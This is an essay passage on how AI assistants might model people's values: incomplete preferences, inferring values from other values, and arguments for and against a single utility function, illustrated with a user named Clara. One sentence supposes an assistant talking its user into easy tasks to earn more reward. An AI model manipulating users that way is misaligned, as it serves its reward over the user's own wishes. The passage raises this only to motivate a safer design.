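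Training from human feedback already works partly this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers typically judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and that may not be the one they would enjoy most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would like a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, even if on reflection they would agree that copyright holders should be able to refuse.

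In Clara's case, role-based standards clearly require leaving the decision to her. But standards can also conflict. An honest answer may be hurtful, for example, and someone has to decide how much each standard counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards together. This doesn't remove the trade-offs, but it makes clearer who is responsible for them.

They also think incomplete preferences could be useful in an assistant itself. An assistant that earned more reward for easy tasks could gain by talking its user into requesting them. It would have no such incentive if it ranked outcomes only against others that followed the same series of requests. In 2024 they thought it was unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

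### Inferring one value from another

Knowing the reasons behind people's preferences can help an observer infer what they would want in situations they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had the chance to show this preference through their behaviour, but we can still be confident that a stranger shares it, because we know that people value their health and that scorpions threaten it.

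De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way, inferring values from other values as well as from actions. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum over other outcomes x of Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of whether x happens.

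In another of the paper's examples, Miriam wants a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and staying well 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. The expected value is −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her. If she learned she was already immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her. An observer who had recorded only that Miriam likes vaccinations would miss this and might send her for another vaccination she didn't need.

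De Font-Reaulx blames the use of utility functions, which can show that Miriam values both vaccination and health but not that she values vaccination because of health. This criticism is fair for methods that attach a reward directly to being vaccinated, but less fair for expected utility theory, which can assign utility only to staying well and derive the vaccine's value from Miriam's beliefs.

The method works best when one value serves another. An observer can use it to infer that Clara wants a high salary because it would make her feel secure, and that she would therefore also like a good pension. But if she values both security and music for their own sake, the method can't determine how much security is worth giving up for music. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected value in a common currency. If so, Clara's brain may contain an exchange rate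 between the two that she can't state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always have one. Brain activity that predicts her choice wouldn't show that she has one, because she can choose music without having judged it better.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

### The case for a single function

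Defenders of a single utility function can reply that a helper often has to act. Suppose the law firm's improved offer expires tonight and Clara has asked her assistant to answer for her, but it can't reach her. If it gives weight w to u₁ and 1 − w to u₂, law with the raise scores 4 + 3w and music scores 8 − 4w. The assistant should accept if w is above 4/7 (about 57%) and refuse if w is below that, and it will do one or the other even if it never calculates w.

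This approach has mathematical support. According to *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024), gaps in incomplete preferences over lotteries can always be filled without breaking the expected utility axioms. An assistant that maximises a weighted average of Clara's two utility functions, with some weight on each, will never pick an option that both rank below another available one. It can therefore use the average to avoid clear losses without claiming that the average is Clara's own utility function.

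But the mathematics doesn't determine how to fill the gaps, and the choice can change who counts as worse off. Burone and Decancq measured well-being by the income that, with perfect health and social relations, a person would find as good as their present life. For someone who can't rank the options precisely, this is a range. Suppose one person's range is €1,000 to €3,000 a month, and another's figure is exactly €1,500. The first person is worse off if we use the bottom of the range, and the second if we use the top. In the Dutch data, only 42% of the people in the poorest tenth using the bottom of the range were still there using the top. Burone and Decancq conclude that any complete ranking requires a value judgement about how to treat the gaps.

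Another defence is that people's choices reveal exchange rates whether or not they like to think in those terms. Someone who says that friendship has no price may still move away from their friends for an extra $40,000 a year, but not for $10,000. Clara would take the law job for an extra $60,000 and refuse it if the firm cut the salary by $30,000. These choices put limits on how she trades money against music, but they don't show that she has an exact rate within those limits. An observer who fitted one function to her choices would report an exact rate anyway. The rate may also depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites work by Tversky and colleagues in which people made systematically different trade-offs when they chose between options than when they adjusted one option to match another.

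The practical defence is stronger. One function is easier to learn than several, and easier to prove wrong. If an observer gives Clara a function for every possible ranking of her options, no choice she makes can count against the model, and the model gives a helper no guidance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and that a long list of comparisons would be of little use in new situations. They suggest compact alternatives, such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities for each option. A developer using these would still have to show that the gaps were in Clara's preferences and not just in the data. Offering her small improvements is one way to check, but it takes more questions than fitting a single function.

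Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on what the assistant does. If it buys Clara's groceries, one function is probably enough, because she trades price against quality every week and will notice if the assistant gets the balance wrong. If it used one function to decide which job advertisements she sees, it could steer her into law or music before she knew she had a choice.
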